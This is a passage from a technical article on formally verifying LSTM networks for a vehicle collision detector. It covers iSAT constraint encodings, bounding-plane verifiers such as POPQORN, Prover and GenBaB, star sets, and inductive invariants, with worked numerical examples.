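$$i\,(1+\exp(-z)) = 1$$

The forget and output gates have the same form. For the candidate, with weighted sum $u$, the definition of tanh can be rearranged to

$$(1-g)\,(1+\exp(2u)) = 2$$

The remaining equations are the LSTM's definitions of the cell state and the hidden state, written out for each unit. Each unit has eleven variables per time step: four weighted sums, three gates, the candidate, the cell state, its tanh and the hidden state. A layer of 50 units over four steps has 2,200 variables, not counting any the solver adds.

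The engineer has to write these equations for only one step. In iSAT's notation, a plain name is a variable's current value and a primed name is its value at the next step. The memory update is therefore $c' = f \cdot c + i \cdot g$, where the gates depend on the new input and the old hidden state $h$. The solver unrolls this step up to the horizon, starting with $c$ and $h$ at zero.

The final constraint negates the property by requiring that the last reading satisfies the braking rule but the score for "unsafe" is no higher than the score for "safe". A tie counts as a violation because the detector warns only when the score for "unsafe" is higher.

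### How iSAT searches

Many SMT solvers divide the work between two programs. A Boolean solver treats each arithmetic constraint as either true or false and proposes a combination of these values, and an arithmetic solver checks whether that combination is possible. *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure* (Fränzle, Herde and colleagues, 2007) describes iSAT, which joins the two more closely. Its Boolean search controls the arithmetic directly, making decisions such as "$x$ is at most 0.5" in the same way as it decides whether a Boolean variable is true.

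The solver alternates between deduction and decision. In deduction, it applies one constraint after another to shrink the ranges of the variables, which is called interval constraint propagation. When this makes no more progress, the solver makes a decision by splitting the range of one variable and continuing with one of the parts. If any variable's range becomes empty, that part contains no solution. The solver then records the combination of bounds that caused the conflict, so that it can avoid that combination elsewhere, and returns to an unexplored part. Once no part remains, it reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable.

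The one-unit cell shows how this works. Its input gate is $i = \sigma(2-4x)$ and its candidate is $g = \tanh(2x)$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. Can $i$ times $g$ reach 0.5? Over the whole range, $i$ is at most 0.881 and $g$ at most 0.964, so the product is at most 0.849. That doesn't settle the question, because $i$ is largest at $x = 0$ and $g$ at $x = 1$. Splitting the range keeps the two maxima closer together:

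| Range of $x$ | Largest $i$ | Largest $g$ | Bound on $i \cdot g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.462 | 0.407 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.731 | 0.635 | 0.464 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.762 | 0.474 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.964 | 0.482 |

Every bound is below 0.5 and the four parts cover the whole range, so the answer is no. The bounds are well above the true peak of 0.398 but close enough for this query.

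The table propagates bounds only from the input to the product. iSAT also works backward from the requirement that the product be at least 0.5. Since $i$ is at most 0.881, $g$ must be at least 0.568, which requires $x$ to be at least 0.322. Since $g$ is at most 0.964, $i$ must be at least 0.519, which requires $x$ to be at most 0.481. On this smaller range, $i$ is at most 0.6708 and $g$ is at most 0.7455, so the product could still just reach 0.5. But these new limits require $i$ to be at least 0.6707, so $x$ must be at most 0.3221, and $g$ to be at least 0.7454, so $x$ must be at least 0.4812. No value of $x$ satisfies both, so backward propagation answers the query without splitting.

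How much each round achieves depends on how the engineer writes the equations. The textbook definition of tanh gives

$$g\,(\exp(u)+\exp(-u)) = \exp(u)-\exp(-u)$$

This is equivalent to the constraint given earlier, but each exponential occurs twice, and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent. For $x$ between 0 and 0.25, $u$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The right-hand side is then at most 1.042 and the factor multiplying $g$ is at least 1.607, so the upper bound on $g$ is 0.649 instead of 0.462. This raises the bound on the product from 0.407 to 0.571, and the first row of the table no longer rules out a solution. The earlier form contains only one exponential and gives the exact limit.

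### What the answers mean

An answer of "unsatisfiable" proves the property up to the horizon. To keep this answer sound, iSAT rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up to the next number the computer can represent. A range may therefore be slightly too wide, but the rounding never excludes a solution.

Bounded model checking searches for a violation within a fixed number of steps, so its proofs hold only up to that number. iSAT links one copy of the step equations, then two, then three, and checks at each length whether the bad state can be reached. A four-step proof is enough for a detector that starts with an empty memory and reads exactly four measurements before it gives its result, but it does not cover the fifth reading of a detector that runs continuously and keeps its memory throughout the journey.

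A positive answer is harder to interpret. In a small example from the *isat3 manual* (2016), the solver reports $a = 3$, $b = 4$ and $c = 5$ as ranges of zero width and confirms that these values are a solution. Usually the ranges have some width, and often iSAT can report only a "candidate solution", which Grundt and colleagues describe as an interval for each variable in which a solution might lie. These intervals form a small box that may contain no solution.

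This can happen because a solver has to stop at some point. Suppose it stops splitting when the range of $x$ is 0.01 wide and ignores any reduction smaller than 0.001. If it is asked whether $i$ times $g$ can equal 0.398, the correct answer is no, because the true peak is 0.3977. But for $x$ between 0.40 and 0.41, the separate bounds on $i$ and $g$ allow a product of 0.404, and backward propagation removes less than 0.001 from either end. The solver therefore returns this box as a candidate. Smaller stopping limits would settle this query, but the same problem would recur with a target closer to the peak. An engineer who receives a candidate must run the actual network on inputs from the box before calling it a counterexample.

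### The equations printed in the 2023 paper

The equations that *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions* prints for this translation, numbered 7 to 23, do not describe an LSTM. Here $k$ numbers the units, and exp10 means 10 to the power of its argument:

| Quantity | Correct constraint | Printed constraint | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output gates | $i(1+\exp(-z)) = 1$ | $i(1+\text{exp10}(z)) = 1$ | The gate closes when it should open, and 2.3 times as steeply |
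| Forget gate | $f(1+\exp(-z)) = 1$ | $f(1+\text{exp10}(f)) = 1$ | The gate is always 0.322, whatever the input |
| Candidate | $g(\exp(u)+\exp(-u)) = \exp(u)-\exp(-u)$ | $g(\text{exp10}(u)+\text{exp10}(-u)) = u-\text{exp10}(-u)$ | At $u = 0$, the candidate is −0.5 instead of 0 |
| New cell state | $f_k c_k + i_k g_k$ for each unit | The sum of these terms over all units | All units share one memory |
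| States used by the gates and memory | Those of the previous step | $h'$ and $c'$, defined as those of the next step | The present depends on the future |

The missing minus sign alone can reverse the solver's answer. Without it, the input gate of the one-unit cell rises with $x$ instead of falling, and the product reaches 0.849 at $x = 1$, where the real cell gives 0.115. The solver would then report that the product can reach 0.5, but running the real cell on the solution would reveal the error. A false proof is more dangerous because it comes with no solution to check. If $x$ is at most 0.4, for example, the product with the wrong sign never exceeds 0.27, so the solver would report a proof that it cannot exceed 0.3, although the real product is 0.398 at $x = 0.4$.

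Most of the evidence suggests that the errors are misprints. The same paper defines the LSTM correctly a few pages earlier. Its constraint for tanh has a closing bracket but no opening one, so no solver could have parsed it as printed. The general formula for the sigmoid uses the ordinary exponential, while the formulas for the gates use powers of ten. Grundt and colleagues, including Fränzle, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, had printed the correct sigmoid constraint in 2022. The second version of the solver, iSAT2, also has built-in operators for sigmoid and tanh, so the experiments may not have used the printed formulas.

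But the minus sign is missing from all five sigmoid equations, which looks less like a typesetting accident. The missing sign would not matter if the exported weights and biases of the gates had the opposite sign, and the powers of ten would not matter if someone had divided those weights and biases by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10. The paper mentions neither adjustment, so readers cannot tell from it alone what the solver received, and the results of both test cases depend on that. Anyone who wants to rely on those results should compare the equations with Moradkhani (2024), *Verification of Neural Networks Containing Non-Linear Activation Functions*, a doctoral dissertation on using iSAT for such networks, and preferably also with the solver's input files.

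### Testing the encoding against the running network

A proof applies to the detector only if the constraints given to the solver describe the detector. The solver cannot check this because it receives only the constraints. An engineer can test whether they do by fixing every input to a recorded value, leaving out the property to be proved, and letting the solver calculate the remaining variables. The range of each variable should then shrink to a very narrow interval around the value that the running network computes.

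The engineer should compare every gate and state, not only the final verdicts, because two quite different networks can often both produce the verdict "safe". In the one-unit cell with $x = 0.4$, for example, the input gate is 0.599, but the printed constraint gives 0.285.

Some test inputs can also hide errors. When the weighted sum is zero, the sigmoid is 0.5 with or without the minus sign, and in either base. At the first step the old cell state is zero, so a wrong forget gate has no effect on the memory. In a network with one unit, summing the terms over all units changes nothing. A useful test therefore needs at least two units and two steps, with inputs that move the gates well away from 0.5. A few hundred random sequences and the extreme corners of the input region would expose all the errors in the table within minutes.

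Another useful check is to give the solver a question with a known answer. If the network is known to miss a warning on some recording, the engineer can add the negated property and shrink the input region to a small box around that recording. An answer of "unsatisfiable" then means the constraints contain an error, such as variable bounds that are too narrow.

### Rounding in the deployed network

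Even a correct encoding describes a slightly different function from the one that runs in the car. The constraints use real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds the result of every operation, typically to about seven significant digits. Processors may also differ in the order in which they add the terms of a sum or in how they calculate the exponential. iSAT's outward rounding does not cover these differences, because it accounts only for rounding errors in the solver's own calculations.

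Rounding errors matter more when the proof leaves a smaller margin. Over two steps, the hidden state of the one-unit cell is at most 0.464. The distance to the limit of 0.5 is more than a million times the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers of that size, so a few rounding errors cannot invalidate the claim. But a detector's verdict depends on which of two scores is larger. Near the decision boundary, the scores are almost equal, so a tiny rounding error can reverse the verdict.

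To allow for rounding, the engineer can prove slightly more than the property requires, namely that the score for "unsafe" exceeds the score for "safe" by at least a small number $\eta$. The proof then carries over to the deployed network if rounding can change the difference between the scores by less than $\eta$. Comparing the deployed network with a high-precision calculation on many sequences gives a good estimate of how large $\eta$ must be, but only a worst-case calculation of the rounding errors can guarantee that it is large enough.

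Compression makes larger changes. If a developer stores weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits to save memory, each weight can be wrong by about 0.004, and a weighted sum of 50 hidden states by up to 0.2. That is hard to cover with a small $\eta$. *MUC-G4* treats the compressed network as a new verification problem and uses the earlier proof to save some work. A developer who plans to compress the detector should do so before verification, and then encode the weights the car will use.

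### Does a special rule for the sigmoid help?

Grundt and colleagues compared three ways of handling the sigmoid in iSAT. In the composed version, the solver reasons separately about the multiplication, addition and exponential in $i(1+\exp(-z)) = 1$. The dedicated version adds a solver rule that treats the sigmoid as a single operation. Because the sigmoid is always increasing, this rule can bound the output using only the sigmoid's values at the ends of the input range, and bound the input using the inverse's values at the ends of the output range. The approximated version replaces the curve between −8 and 8 with a staircase of boxes, each 0.5 wide.

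They tested these on 16 feedforward networks that advise a train to brake. The networks had two to five hidden layers and between 24 and 500 neurons in those layers. They received the speed of the rear train and the positions of both trains, and should call for emergency braking when the rear train could no longer stop 400 metres short of the one in front. Four questions about each network made 64 runs, each with a limit of four hours:

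| Encoding of the sigmoid | Runs finished | Total time, including unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 36 of 64 | 4.87 days |
| Composed | 32 of 64 | 5.74 days |
| Approximated | 26 of 64 | 7.14 days |

The staircase performed worst of the three versions, although it was meant to make the problem easier. The group suspects that the many cases, one for each box, overloaded the Boolean search. The approximation is also too coarse for some proofs. In one scenario, the other two versions proved that two of the networks always brake, while the staircase gave only a candidate solution for one network and timed out on the other.

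The group then tried the harder task of proving that the network always advises braking when the trains are less than 400 metres apart and the rear one is travelling at 20 to 80 metres per second. The composed version proved this for two of the 16 networks, and the dedicated version for the same two and four more, including one with 200 neurons. But on 360 problems about handwritten digits, with networks of 588 and 1,176 neurons, the dedicated version proved 119 and the composed version 118. Grundt and colleagues concluded that a dedicated rule may not be worth the programming effort unless the function occurs very often.

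The small difference is plausible, because $i$ and $z$ each occur only once in the composed constraint. Propagation through its parts therefore gives the same limits as the dedicated rule, apart from rounding, and the rule only saves some steps. With the textbook form of tanh, propagation loses precision as well as taking extra steps, so a dedicated rule should help more there. The form with a single exponential should also help. The experiments did not include tanh or any multiplication of one gate by another quantity, so they are weak evidence of how the comparison would turn out for an LSTM.

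### Why solving time can outgrow the encoding

Moradkhani and colleagues note that their encoding grows linearly with the size of the LSTM. This is true if size means the number of weights, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of units, because every unit in a layer receives the hidden state of every other unit. For their satellite networks with 100, 200 and 400 units, the solver handled 230,782, 881,349 and 3,441,142 variables, nearly four times as many at each doubling. Twelve years earlier, in the *Conclusion* of a book on iSAT, Herde (2011) had reported formulas with tens of thousands of variables.

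A large encoding takes time to read, but splitting the input ranges can add far more work. A detector that reads three quantities at four steps has twelve inputs. Halving the range of each input once gives 4,096 boxes, and halving them all again gives nearly 17 million. The solver rarely has to check every box, because propagation often excludes a large box at once and each recorded dead end can exclude others. The number it must check depends on the weights and on how close the network comes to violating the property, so it can't be predicted from the number of variables alone.

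The number of variables is a poor guide to whether a solver will finish. For the satellite network with 140 tanh units, iSAT2 needed 32 seconds. The network with 160 units had 30% more variables but took 18 minutes, and with 180 units iSAT2 did not finish within the 24-hour limit. The sigmoid networks had almost the same numbers of variables, and iSAT2 solved them in 36, 47 and 59 seconds.

Grundt and colleagues noticed that iSAT spent much of its time preparing long sums, which occur in every layer of a network. The solver was grouping the terms one at a time, so a sum of a thousand terms became a thousand nested additions. Grouping them in balanced pairs reduced the preparation time and, more surprisingly, the solving time. Solving time still grew exponentially with the length of the sum, and beyond 4,096 terms both versions of the solver ran out of memory.

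Newer exact methods mostly focus on piecewise linear networks. *SART* (2026) encodes ReLU and similar functions using absolute values, but it does not fully support the smooth tanh, arguing that arithmetic with such functions is undecidable in general. The theorem it cites relies on the sine function, however, and Isac and colleagues showed that the question is still open for networks with only sigmoid and tanh. *SART* suggests using the "hard" tanh instead, which consists of three straight pieces and is already common in small models. A developer who can choose the activation functions could do the same in an LSTM, although the gate multiplications would remain.

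Other recent tools combine search with approximation. NeuralSAT, an entrant in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), uses the same kind of Boolean search as iSAT and also records dead ends, but it uses an approximation of the network to rule out parts of the search. For sigmoid and tanh, such approximations are usually bounding lines, which take little computation to check. *Certified but Private* (2026), which is about proving a property of a network without revealing its weights, shows that checking four points per neuron is enough to confirm that the lines enclose the curve, however wide the range.

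## Bounding the network's output one time step at a time

The verifier can also use bounding lines and planes to check the property without a search. It starts from the input region and computes a set that contains every state the LSTM can be in after the first measurement. From that set it computes another for the second measurement, and so on up to the horizon. If the last set contains no bad output, the property holds. Because there is no search, the calculation always finishes, often in seconds on networks that would take an exact solver hours. But each set is an over-approximation, so the result may be "unknown".

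### How intervals lose precision

The simplest set gives every quantity its own lower and upper bound. In the one-unit cell, with inputs $x$ between 0 and 1, this gives an upper bound of 0.849 on the product of the input gate and the candidate, as in the solver example, although the true maximum is about 0.398. The bound is loose because separate intervals do not capture that both quantities depend on the same $x$.

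The excess builds up in the memory because at each step the cell keeps 0.881 of its old memory and adds the new product. After three steps, the memory $c$ is at most $1 + 0.881 + 0.776 = 2.657$ times the bound on the product. This limit is 2.26 using the interval bound on the product and 1.06 using the product's true maximum. So $c$ does stay below 2 over three steps, but the interval bound is too loose to prove it.

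In this cell the difference between the two bounds keeps growing but never exceeds 3.8, because the forget gate shrinks the error from earlier steps along with the memory. The difference may grow larger in a trained LSTM. Its forget gate depends on the input and can come close to 1, in which case almost all of the error carries over to the next step. Its hidden state also enters all four weighted sums at the next step, so a wide range for $h$ widens the range of every gate.

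### Planes that keep the dependence on the input

A linear bound limits a quantity by a weighted sum of the quantities it depends on, instead of by a single number. Let $z = 2-4x$ be the weighted sum that enters the input gate and $u = 2x$ the one that enters the candidate. Then $z$ lies between −2 and 2, $u$ lies between 0 and 2, and the product $\sigma(z)\tanh(u)$ forms a curved surface over that rectangle. The following plane lies above the surface everywhere:

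$$\sigma(z)\tanh(u) \;\le\; 0.116\,z + 0.232\,u + 0.232$$

Substituting the definitions of $z$ and $u$ gives

$$0.116\,(2-4x) + 0.232\,(2x) + 0.232 = 0.464$$

The terms in $x$ cancel because the gate's contribution falls exactly as fast as the candidate's rises, so the product is at most 0.464 for every input. The memory after three steps is therefore at most $0.464 \times 2.657 = 1.23$, which proves that $c$ stays below 2.

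In a full LSTM, the verifier first finds the range of every weighted sum at the current time step. For each unit, it then fits a lower and an upper plane to each of the three products. To bound the memory after the third measurement, it replaces every product with one of its planes, which leaves a weighted sum of measurements and states from the second step. It replaces those states in the same way until only measurements remain. An upper bound on the total requires the lower plane for any quantity with a negative weight.

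The result is a linear function of the measurements, so its maximum over a box is always at a corner. If the input region also contains linear constraints between time steps, such as limits on acceleration, finding the maximum means solving a linear program, which standard software does quickly.

The verifier still has to choose the planes, and the plane that fits a surface best is not always the most useful. Over the rectangle in the example, the plane that stays closest to the surface on average is roughly $0.164z + 0.116u + 0.329$. It fits well in corners of the rectangle that no input reaches, but after substitution it becomes $0.657 - 0.424x$, which equals 0.657 at $x = 0$, where the true product is zero.

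| Bound on the product | Largest product | Largest memory after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.849 | 2.26 |
| Plane with the best average fit | 0.657 | 1.75 |
| Plane chosen for this question | 0.464 | 1.23 |
| True maximum | 0.398 | 1.06 |

Only the last of the three bounding methods can prove, for example, that the memory stays below 1.5.

### POPQORN

Ko and colleagues introduced bounding planes for LSTMs in 2019 with their program POPQORN. It finds each plane by gradient descent, adjusting the plane's three coefficients in many small steps. The group tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by cutting each image into 4, 7 or 14 strips that the LSTM reads one after another. For each image, POPQORN searched for the largest $\varepsilon$ for which it could prove that changing every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ leaves the classification the same.

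With 32 units, the average provable change was 0.0202 for four steps, 0.0165 for seven and 0.0099 for fourteen. Ko and colleagues also ran an attack, a program that searches for small changes that alter the classification. The changes it found averaged 0.2546, 0.2635 and 0.3148. The true limit lies between the provable change and the one the attack found, and the ratio between them grows from 13 at four steps to 32 at fourteen. A better attack might close part of that gap. But the provable change halved as the sequences became longer, while the attack needed slightly larger changes, so the ratio most likely grows because approximation errors accumulate. The number of units mattered much less. At four steps, the average provable change was 0.0218 for both 64 and 128 units.

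The calculations were slow. A server with 16 graphics processors took about four hours for 1,000 four-step samples, which is nearly four minutes of processor time per sample. It took a day for 1,000 fourteen-step samples.

POPQORN can also calculate bounds for input changes at a single time step. Ko and colleagues used this to find the words in a question that most affect how an LSTM classifies it. For a collision detector, the same calculation would give an amount of error that one reading can contain without changing the classification, if the others are exact. That could help an engineer decide which sensor needs the most attention.

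### Prover

Ryou and colleagues' verifier, Prover, finds the planes faster. To find a lower plane, it picks 100 random points in the rectangle and solves a small linear program for the plane that lies below the surface at those points and as close to it as possible. The plane may still rise above the surface between the sampled points, which would make it unsound, so Prover calculates the farthest it rises above the surface and lowers it by that amount. This maximum must occur at a corner, or at a point where the surface and the plane have the same slope along an edge or in the interior. For the products in an LSTM, simple polynomial equations give all of these points.

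Prover then adjusts the planes to suit the property being verified. For each product, it computes five lower planes, one from points in the whole rectangle and four from points in the triangles formed by the rectangle's diagonals. All five are valid over the rectangle, and so is any weighted average of them. Prover starts with random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent to raise the final bound on the network's output. In the small example from the first section, this raised the bound from −0.11 to 0.01.

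Also unlike POPQORN, Prover bounds the difference between two scores directly. POPQORN computes a lower bound for one score and an upper bound for the other, then compares them. This loses information because both scores depend on the same hidden states. A hidden state that raises both scores equally does not affect the verdict, and its contribution cancels when the verifier works with the difference.

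Ryou and colleagues compared Prover and POPQORN on a seven-step MNIST network with 32 units, using ten images and changing one strip at a time. Prover certified larger changes than POPQORN at every step. For changes to the first strip, which are the hardest to handle, POPQORN took an average of 2,160 seconds per image, Prover with adjusted weights took 348, and Prover with a single plane per bound took 65.

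They then allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.01 and tested 100 correctly classified images on each network. With one layer of 32 units and four steps, Prover proved 91% of the cases with adjusted weights and 89% with single planes. With three layers, it proved 95% with adjusted weights and 65% with single planes. The adjustment evidently matters most when a bound has to pass through many products. Longer sequences still reduced the success rate, and at seven steps Prover proved only 63% of the cases for the one-layer network, even with adjusted weights.

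Ryou and colleagues also verified LSTMs that recognise spoken words. A preprocessing stage first splits the sound into frequencies, squares their strengths and takes logarithms, and the verifier has to bound these operations too. On recordings of spoken digits, with two layers of 32 units and about 15 steps, the verifier proved 70% of the cases for noise at −80 decibels using single planes as bounds. When the group replaced the linear bounds with intervals in the preprocessing alone, the share fell to 20%. Developers of a detector that smooths or rescales its measurements should therefore use linear bounds for that stage as well.

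The noise levels were very low, since −80 decibels is a ten-thousandth of the recording's peak amplitude. On a harder task with 35 words, using a network with two layers of 50 units, Prover verified 46% of the cases at −100 decibels, a hundred-thousandth of the peak.

In the task most similar to collision detection, an LSTM with four layers of 256 units classified what a person was doing from motion-sensor data. It read up to six seconds of accelerations and rotation rates in half-second windows. As before, adjusting the weights increased the share of successful proofs at every size of input change. Prover can therefore run on networks of this size, although the property it checked was still local robustness.

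### Splitting the ranges that cause the most error

If the planes are too loose, the verifier can split a range in two and bound each part separately. The product of the forget gate $f$ and the old memory $c$ shows why this helps. If $f$ is at least $f_{min}$ and $c$ is at least $c_{min}$, then $(f - f_{min})(c - c_{min})$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives a lower plane:

$$f \cdot c \;\ge\; c_{min}\, f + f_{min}\, c - f_{min}\, c_{min}$$

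The other combinations of minimum and maximum give a second lower plane and two upper ones. Suppose $f$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and $c$ between 0 and 1. At the midpoint, the true product is 0.35 and the planes allow values from 0.25 to 0.45. The largest error is always a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, here $0.4 \times 1 / 4 = 0.1$. Splitting the range of $c$ in half therefore halves the largest error in each part, and splitting both ranges in half quarters it.

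Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, turned this into a general method called GenBaB. It begins with linear bounds and splits only if they fail to prove the property. To decide what to split, it estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound. The middle is often not the best place to split a curved function, so before verification GenBaB computes good splitting points for each kind of operation in the network and stores them in a table. This step is done once per network and took 761 seconds for LSTMs. The memory $c_t$ can be particularly useful to split, because it enters both a multiplication by the next forget gate and a tanh, and a single split tightens the bounds on both.

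GenBaB extends an existing verifier, α,β-CROWN, which already adjusts its linear bounds to suit the property being verified. Shi and colleagues compared both verifiers with Prover on three LSTMs, limiting the splitting to 300 seconds per image. One was the seven-step MNIST network from Prover's tests. They trained the other two on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and these networks read each photograph in four patches.

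| Network | Change per pixel | Prover | α,β-CROWN | GenBaB | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 steps, 32 units | 0.01 | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 units | 1/255 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 units | 1/255 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

The numbers are out of 100 images. The CIFAR-10 results look worse than they are, because Shi and colleagues had removed the images that a basic linear method could already verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. Even so, splitting added only two to five images per LSTM, whereas it raised the number from 4 to 60 for a feedforward network with sine activations.

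One possible reason is that GenBaB saves time by not recalculating the ranges of later quantities after a split. In an LSTM, a narrower range for the memory at the first step would narrow the ranges at all later steps, but GenBaB gets little of this benefit. The refinement method of Lin and Hong does recalculate these ranges, so each split tightens the bounds on everything after it. Among the hidden units whose weighted sums can be either positive or negative, it selects those that most influence the output and splits them, starting from the earliest time step. This 2026 method applies only to plain recurrent networks, whereas the LSTM results of Prover and GenBaB all date from before 2025. Combining Lin and Hong's method with plane bounds for LSTM products would be a natural next step.

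The last column of the table also provides a check on soundness, since a sound verifier cannot prove more images than the attack fails to break. Shi and colleagues found a published result that fails this check. Another verifier had reportedly proved 96 of 100 images for a feedforward sigmoid network, but an attack had already found counterexamples for eight of them.

### Star sets

A star set describes possible states by a centre, some direction vectors and linear constraints on how far a state may lie along each direction:

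$$\{\, s_0 + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k \;:\; A\alpha \le b \,\}$$

In the one-unit cell, the weighted sums $z = 2-4x$ and $u = 2x$ form a star with centre $(2, 0)$, a single direction $(-4, 2)$ and a coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This star is a line segment containing exactly the pairs $(z, u)$ that the cell can produce, whereas intervals include the whole rectangle around it.

Weighted sums cause no error because the verifier can apply the weights directly to the centre and the directions. For a curved function or a product, it represents the result with a new coefficient and constrains that coefficient with lines or planes. It can keep several planes for the same product and use a linear program to find the best bound they jointly imply, whereas Prover has to combine its candidate planes into one before substituting. The disadvantage of stars is that every unit and time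 step adds coefficients and constraints, which slows the linear programs.

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues developed an exact and an over-approximate version of this method in *Star-based reachability analysis of deep neural networks*. Tran, Choi and colleagues extended it to recurrent networks in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (2023). They report that their exact version is ten times as fast as earlier methods and their over-approximate version 100 to 5,000 times as fast. LSTMs need the over-approximate version, because a finite number of stars has only flat sides and cannot exactly match the curve of a sigmoid or a tanh. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) applied star sets to LSTMs that classify sounds, another task in which the network reads a sequence of measurements.

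*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) uses a Lipschitz constant instead of sets of states. This constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If the score for "unsafe" exceeds the score for "safe" by 0.6 on some recording, and the difference can change by at most 20 times the change in the input, then no input change smaller than 0.03 can reverse the verdict. This is convenient for local robustness, but a single constant that holds over a wide region must allow for the place where the output changes fastest, so it can be very pessimistic elsewhere.

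### Proving that two networks nearly agree

A developer may compress a detector after verifying it. *DiffRNN* (2020) is a method for proving that two recurrent networks with the same structure give nearly the same outputs, and it covers LSTMs.

Bounding each network separately and subtracting the results gives bounds too loose to be useful. For example, intervals put the memory of the one-unit cell between 0 and 2.26 after three steps. If a developer compares the cell with an identical copy, separate intervals allow a difference of up to 2.26, although the true difference is zero.

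Tracking the difference itself through the network is much better. Suppose compression changes the weighted sums of the input gate and the candidate by at most 0.02 each and leaves the rest of the cell unchanged. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the gate changes by at most 0.005. The tanh's slope is at most 1, so the candidate changes by at most 0.02. Their product then changes by less than 0.023, and the memory after three steps by less than 0.061. In a full LSTM, the change in the hidden state also feeds back into the gates, so the difference can grow faster.

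*DiffRNN* computes linear bounds on such differences and uses dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints, to confirm that the bounds are sound. On average, DiffRNN was 2.73 times as accurate as POPQORN and 60% faster.

This could avoid a second full verification of a collision detector. As with rounding errors, the first proof also holds for the compressed detector if compression changes the difference between the two scores by less than the margin $\eta$ in that proof. The bound on this change must be proved over the same input region as the first proof. Agreement between the detectors doesn't establish safety on its own, because a compressed detector that agrees with an unsafe original is also unsafe.

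### From small changes to a braking rule

The LSTM results for POPQORN, Prover and GenBaB all concern local robustness, which involves small input changes that are much easier to bound than wide input regions. In the one-unit cell, if every input lies between 0.39 and 0.41, even plain intervals bound the memory after three steps at 1.09, close to the true maximum of 1.06. For inputs between 0 and 1, the bound is 2.26. Proving robustness to small changes in a high share of cases is therefore weak evidence that a method could verify a braking rule for all speeds and distances.

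A verifier can divide a wide region into small boxes and bound each one separately. For a detector with twelve inputs, using boxes that each cover 2% of every input's range would require $50^{12}$ boxes, or more than $10^{20}$. The number could be far smaller in practice, because limits on acceleration exclude most of the boxes and the verifier can use much larger ones wherever the network's classification is far from changing. The detector also has far fewer inputs than the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Since the final bound adds up the effects of all inputs, each of the detector's inputs should be able to vary over a larger range. An experiment on a trained detector is needed to show whether these advantages are enough to verify a wide region.

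The form of the braking rule is less of an obstacle. The rule contains products of speeds, but a verifier that can bound the products inside an LSTM can bound these as well. With $s_{unsafe}$ and $s_{safe}$ for the two scores, the property becomes

$$\max\big(\, s_{unsafe} - s_{safe},\;\; d \cdot a - v_{ego}\,(v_{ego} - v_{lead}) \,\big) > 0$$

where $d$, $v_{ego}$ and $v_{lead}$ come from the last reading. Whenever the rule requires braking, the second expression is zero or negative, so the first must be positive, which means that the detector warns.

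Shi and colleagues verified a property of this kind for a feedforward network that plans the output of power stations. The physical constraints on the plan contained products, squares and sines, and GenBaB treated these constraints as part of the network. Of 23 cases, an attack found a counterexample for one and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, the verifier proved only 16.

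## Proving safety for sequences of any length and with the vehicle in the loop

Solvers and linear bounds cover a fixed number of time steps, but a detector in a car may run for hours. In the one-unit cell, the memory $c$ is at most 2.40 after ten steps but can reach 2.51 after eleven. A proof that $c$ stays below 2.5 for ten steps, starting from an empty memory, does not cover the eleventh step because the memory is no longer empty after the first step.

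The detector can avoid this problem by clearing its memory whenever a new measurement arrives and rereading the latest ten measurements. Every verdict then comes from ten steps that start with an empty memory, so the ten-step proof covers the whole journey apart from the first nine measurements. This takes ten times as much computation, which hardly matters for a small network. The greater disadvantage is that a detector taking a measurement every half second loses all information older than about five seconds, such as the last sighting of a motorcycle that disappeared behind a lorry.

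A detector that keeps its memory throughout the journey needs an inductive invariant or a proof that old memories fade.

### An invariant for the one-unit cell

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the starting state and that no single step can leave. If it contains no bad state either, the network can never reach one, however long it runs. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, state this as three conditions. For an LSTM whose step function is $F$ and whose bad states form the set $B$, a candidate set $I$ must satisfy

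$$(c_0, h_0) \in I$$
$$(c, h) \in I \;\Rightarrow\; F(c, h, x) \in I \quad \text{for every allowed input } x$$
$$I \cap B = \varnothing$$

The middle condition concerns one step only, so a verifier can check it without unrolling the network.

In the one-unit cell, each step keeps a share $f = 0.881$ of the old memory and adds at most $m = 0.398$. Suppose that $c$ is at most some number $C$. After another step it is at most $fC + m$, which does not exceed $C$ as long as

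$$C \ge \frac{m}{1-f}$$

The smallest such $C$ is 3.34, which satisfies $0.881 \times 3.34 + 0.398 = 3.34$. The memory starts at zero, so it never exceeds 3.34. No smaller limit is possible, because a constant input of 0.41 brings the memory arbitrarily close to 3.34.

A verifier that uses an upper bound on $m$ instead of its true maximum gets a weaker limit on $c$. The formula gives 7.12 with the interval bound of 0.849, and 3.89 with the bound of 0.464 from the best plane in the previous section. These differences barely change the bound on the hidden state, because tanh is nearly flat for such large values, but they can still determine whether a proof succeeds. If $c$ is at most 3.34, the hidden state stays below 0.7293, which proves that it never reaches 0.73. The other two limits are too loose to prove this.

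### When the forget gate is close to 1

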